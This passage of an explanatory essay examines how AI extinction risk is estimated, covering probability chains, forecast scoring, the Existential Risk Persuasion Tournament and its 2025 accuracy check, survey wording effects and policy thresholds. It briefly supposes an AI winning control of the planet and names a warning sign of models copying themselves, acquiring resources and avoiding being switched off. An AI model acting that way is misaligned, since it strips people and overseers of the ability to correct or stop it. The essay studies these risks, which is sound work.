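If the chance of direct killing is 0.1%, the chance of control is 5%, and the chance of extinction after control is 20%, the total chance of extinction is 0.1% + (5% × 20%), or 1.1%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The table shows how the total changes when one of them changes.

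| Assumption | Direct killing | Control | Extinction after control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.1% | 5% | 20% | 1.1% |
| Scattered people make direct killing impossible | 0% | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Rival AIs, strikes and good security halve the chance of control | 0.1% | 2.5% | 20% | 0.6% |
| An AI in control would nearly always spare some people | 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Direct killing is much easier than RAND thought | 3% | 5% | 20% | 4.0% |

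People living far apart are harder to kill directly, but their dispersal doesn't limit the other risks. On the starting figures, the argument from resilience would remove less than a tenth of the risk even if it worked perfectly, and it may remove less. If an AI tried to kill everyone, missed some islanders and still ended up running the planet, that future would count under the formula's second term instead of its first, and the islanders would face the same 20% as anyone else under AI control.

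The argument matters much more to someone who starts from the last row, where direct killing makes up three-quarters of the total. It is therefore a much better reply to people who fear a sudden plague than to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI to use up the Earth's resources, a danger that belongs in the second term. A sceptic who wants to rebut Yudkowsky and Soares needs to show that an AI is unlikely to win control, or that it would leave people somewhere to live.

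### A similar chain for permanent tyranny

Carlsmith deliberately left out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so his 5% doesn't include the risk of controlled societies. A similar chain for a permanent global tyranny might look like this, again with illustrative figures.

| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Chance | Historical record |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace most soldiers, police and officials | 65% | None |
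| A small group uses it to take over a major country | 20% | Many coups and failed democracies, none involving such AI |
| The regime outlasts plots, revolts and its founders | 50% | Hundreds of autocrats and protest campaigns, but always with human soldiers and officials |
| No free country remains to threaten it | 10% | None, since no government has ever ruled the world |
| Nobody can ever reverse its rule | 30% | None |

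The product is about 0.2%. It can't simply be added to Carlsmith's figure, because a tyranny might itself lose control to its AI.

Historical frequencies need careful interpretation even where they exist. Svolik's figures for how autocrats lose power cover only those who lost it, so they show that insiders are the usual danger but not how often a ruler falls in a given year. More relevant to the third step, 87% of regimes survived the year after a dictator died in office. A regime with those odds at each of five successions would have about an even chance of surviving all five. But rulers who die in office are usually the secure ones, and no past regime can show how much AI would change the odds.

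Estimates can vary most for the steps that have no historical record. Doubling the chance that a small group takes over a major country would double the total to 0.4%. Someone who thought it fairly likely that one regime or alliance would come to dominate the world, and that AI would make its rule irreversible, might put the last two steps at 50% and 60%. That would raise the total from 0.2% to about 2% without changing any of the steps that historians can study.

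## Can probabilities of unprecedented catastrophe be checked?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way they would check a weather forecast, because there may be no one left to notice that it was too low, and survival wouldn't show how much too high it was. Researchers have begun to test some related forecasts, such as how quickly AI will improve. It is much less clear that people who do well on those questions also know more about extinction.

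### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain. Checking this requires a long run of forecasts, because one day's weather can't show it. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because someone who gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

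The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for being decisive. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes it as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over many questions.

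Suppose one forecast gives a 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and another gives 3%. If people survive, the forecasts will score about 0.00001 and 0.0009, both close to the perfect score of 0, and if people don't survive, no one will be left to calculate the scores.

Survival would be slightly better evidence for the lower forecast, which gave it a 99.62% chance, than for the higher one, which gave it 97%. Dividing one by the other gives 1.027, so surviving until 2100 favours the lower forecast by only 1.027 to 1. The number of comparable, independent survivals needed to favour it by ten to one is:

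*n* = ln 10 ÷ ln(0.9962 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 86

Each of the 86 survivals would have to be something like another planet that developed AI and got through the same period. A single extinction would favour the 3% forecast by nearly eight to one, cancelling out the evidence from about 78 survivals.

A forecaster's record on ordinary questions helps little in judging their forecasts of such small probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The first is clearly better, but it would take about a trillion forecasts for their Brier scores to show this reliably, because the two differ only on very unlikely events, where the squared errors are tiny compared with the effect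 of chance.

The *logarithmic score*, based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, would need about a hundred million forecasts. It punishes underestimates severely, since anyone who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters who are unsure between a tiny risk and a larger one therefore have a reason to report something near the top of their range. (This may not be a bias. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should act on the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one.)

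### Humanity's record of survival

Humanity's survival for roughly 300,000 years doesn't by itself show that the risk of extinction has been low. Concluding that it does would be an example of *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be examined. Any people who look back over their own history will find no extinction in it, whether they were safe or lucky.

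If half of 1,000 civilisations face a 1% chance of extinction and the other half a 90% chance, then on average 495 of the safer ones and 50 of the others survive. All 545 survivors have the same record of no extinction. An outsider who met a survivor could be about 91% sure that it came from the safer half, so survival is some evidence of safety. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can reason the same way about themselves, because they could not have observed their own extinction.

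The bias is much weaker for smaller disasters. The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's population but left many survivors to record it, so the small number of such plagues in the historical record is evidence of how often they occur. For asteroids, scientists can also count craters on the Moon, where the record of impacts doesn't depend on human survival.

However, no superintelligence has existed in the 300,000 years of human history. It is also hard to extrapolate from the harm AI has done so far. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current AI, and people mostly worry about future AI.

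### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 0.38% and 3% forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and disease. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast individually, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The two groups later debated each other. The institute paid prizes for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

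A summary on the EA Forum gives the median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
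| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that superforecasters' median estimates were a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes combined. The specialists' medians were 20% and 6%.

Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. These percentages are rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't necessarily give the median forecaster's ratio. Still, although the forecasters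 thought extinction by AI very unlikely, they apparently had much less faith in humanity's ability to survive an AI catastrophe than a nuclear war, presumably because an AI could search for survivors.

Members of each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the AI specialists put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

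Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

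Participants gave more practical explanations in a discussion of the announcement. One recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Another would have liked to talk through disagreements on calls instead of in written comments. But people in the institute's smaller 2023 project had much more time together and still hardly anyone changed their mind, so a better format might not have helped much.

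The choice of participants probably mattered more. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry more about AI. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI generally did the same for nuclear war and disease, which suggests many were expressing a general view of how fragile the world is as well as their knowledge of AI.

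### The accuracy check in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

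| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of these four results alone favours the specialists' view of AI progress by between two and four to one. Multiplying those ratios together gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent. They are closely related, because a forecaster who underestimated AI in general would have been wrong about all four, so it is probably fairer to count them as one or two surprises.

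Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this brought their forecasts closer to the outcome only in AI.

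Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending current trends. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. These rules would be useless for predicting a break with the past.

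The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Forecasting records up to 2025 therefore don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is more credible.

Still, superforecasters' estimates were low partly because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive soon, and the AI results make that doubt look less reasonable. The results provide much less evidence about what such AI would do. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom has declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

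### How wording changes the answer

In the same research, the institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out.

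Perhaps people think of percentages as running from 1 to 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. The examples may also have suggested that the answer should be small. Since the institute changed both at once, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

Other public surveys are no more consistent. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, cites its own earlier survey of Americans. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. That median for AI alone is three times the 5% that the institute's respondents gave for all causes together.

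Even identical wording doesn't guarantee similar answers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two online samples, each of more than 200 people, who answered the same question from a researcher named Greenberg. One sample's median was 1% and the other's was 0.00001%. Greenberg offered 18 options, six of them below 1%. In an earlier study by other researchers, the lowest option was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so respondents couldn't report a risk of one in a million.

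Specialists and superforecasters are probably less suggestible than the public. A member of the institute's staff, commenting personally on the announcement, thought that most of the specialists had already thought through their views and that superforecasters were more used to probabilities. But one reader replied that the effect could be far weaker than it was on the public and still matter greatly. If asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the specialists' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000. Nobody had tested this effect on either group when the tournament's results came out.

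### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

The tournament couldn't pay people in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100, so it used *reciprocal scoring*. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing good forecasters into two separate groups, asking each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast, and giving larger prizes for closer predictions.

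They explain with an example why this might produce honest answers. Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could all win by saying zero without doing any research. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful research, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same answer. Their best strategy is then to do the research too.

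The method did well in an experiment on questions with known answers. Forecasters rewarded for predicting one another's forecasts were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a third group, which had no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 American policies would affect deaths from Covid-19.

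Extinction is a harder case because research may not lead everyone to the same answer. If careful forecasters still disagree by a factor of ten, the best way to win a tournament may be to guess the fashionable estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect forecasters in later tournaments to start from the published medians of the first, which could make estimates converge even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

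The 2022 results show how hard reciprocal scores are to interpret. The superforecasters who predicted others' forecasts best put the chance of human extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best specialists put it at 0.24%, both far below their groups' medians. If people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to predict events well, this is a reason to favour lower estimates. But these top groups included only 16 superforecasters and five specialists. Superforecasters also outscored specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known from years of forecasting together.

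Answers to questions of this kind are also easy to misreport. The institute at first presented the expert panel's 23% for rapid AI progress as a probability, but it was a prediction of what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030.

To see why the two differ, suppose one panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise, so her best answer is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Another panellist is certain that progress will be moderate, but he gives the same answer because he expects 26% of a divided panel to call it rapid.

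The institute corrected the wording by early December 2025. One of the report's authors had defended asking about the panel's future opinion because the institute could score the answers. That is an advantage, but the institute could also have asked each expert for their own probability.

### Early signs of danger

Another approach is to ask forecasters what they would conclude if some warning sign appeared, since the sign can come soon enough to check even if the catastrophe wouldn't. In the institute's 2023 project, described on the EA Forum, sceptics and worried specialists looked for the questions answerable by 2030 that they expected to change their minds the most.

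One was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the project, said in an interview that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. If it didn't, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09% to be consistent with those figures. The sceptics' estimate would therefore change substantially only if the evaluator reached a conclusion they thought very unlikely.

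According to Karger, the best of these questions would have narrowed the roughly 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point on average. Most of the disagreement concerned what would happen later. If the warning sign did appear, it would show that the sceptics had been wrong to consider it so unlikely, but it would not test their view that even then catastrophe would have only a 1% chance.

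After the 2022 tournament, the institute also asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among specialists it rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians under the same assumption were 3% and 7%. With both the assumption and the longer period, the specialists' median was just over twice the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

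However, conditional forecasts are risky guides to policy, because a condition can be a symptom as well as a cause. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. A forecaster might predict more deaths in places with a mandate, even if she thinks mandates save lives, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Forecasters might also give a higher chance of AI catastrophe if governments restrict AI, because governments would be most likely to do so after a frightening incident. A better way to estimate a law's effect is to ask forecasters to imagine that it takes effect immediately while everything else stays the same.

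### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore forecasts of extinction by AI, though they don't object to them as an academic exercise. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. Insurers use records of similar events, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. Physicists can use a well-tested theory to calculate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates based on it "feelings dressed up as numbers".

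Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and they then work among colleagues who agree. Giving a high p(doom) can also be a way to show that one belongs. The numbers don't make communication much clearer either. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

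Their strongest argument is about legitimacy. A government that stops a company from releasing an AI model imposes a real cost on the company and owes it a reason that reasonable people could accept, and somebody else's guess is a poor one. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to give more attention to forecasts of economic effects and AI abilities, which people can check.

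Aryeh Englander replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the danger, governments should also ask whether their policies would be adequate if it turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but this goes beyond what their own argument supports, because it is also a probability judgement that nobody can check.

Marcus also thinks that not knowing the size of a risk doesn't protect us from it, and gives synthetic biology as an example. Nobody can say precisely how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, but that is no argument against taking precautions.

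Another reader of the essay raised a difficulty that applies to both high and low estimates. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure a mission would divert it. The chance of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a terrible mistake. A 1% forecast for AI could likewise mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but people will work hard to avert it. Before using such a figure to decide how much effort to make, a government needs to know how much effort the forecaster assumed.

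In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than one number. Suppose a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. One face in six is known to have a star, and Lohn calls this share, about 17%, the *Belief*. As many as four faces could have stars, so the *Plausibility* is about 67%. The gap between the two measures ignorance. An estimate based only on the three visible faces would be 33%, and that figure alone would not show how much is unknown.

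Two experts might both give AI a 25% chance of causing extinction, one with strong evidence on both sides and the other guessing from almost no evidence. In Lohn's method, the first could divide their confidence into 25% for catastrophe, 75% against and 0% ignorance, and the second into 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Both divisions give a probability of 25% because the evidence for catastrophe is a quarter of all the evidence.

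Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. These are sensible questions, but the answers would still be guesses, as Lohn admits. The results also depend heavily on how analysts combine those guesses. If two independent experts put 15% and 20% of their confidence in catastrophe and leave the rest uncommitted, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead count the rest as evidence against catastrophe, one common rule gives 4%.

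A government often doesn't need a precise probability to make a decision. In a comment on Marcus's 2023 essay, Englander suggests starting with the decision and working out how high the risk would have to be to change it. If every plausible estimate is on the same side of that threshold, the government doesn't need to refine them.

Suppose a $10 billion safety measure would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's output. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above $10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $100 trillion), or 0.1%. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and the specialists at 12%, so both groups should support the measure even if their estimates are ten times too high. The experiments on wording make it conceivable that the estimates are a thousand times too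 high, in which case neither group should support it.

The method breaks down if the loss is almost unlimited. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could value the loss a million times higher, which would lower the threshold to one in a billion. No forecast is reliable enough to show that a risk is below that, so almost any precaution would seem worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

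The two groups' disagreement matters when the threshold falls between their estimates. If the measure cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and specialists would support it while superforecasters would not. In such a case, Englander advises comparing the cost of further research with the value of a better decision, then breaking the question into parts and studying the ones most likely to change the answer. With $500 billion at stake, a government could afford a lot of research before deciding.
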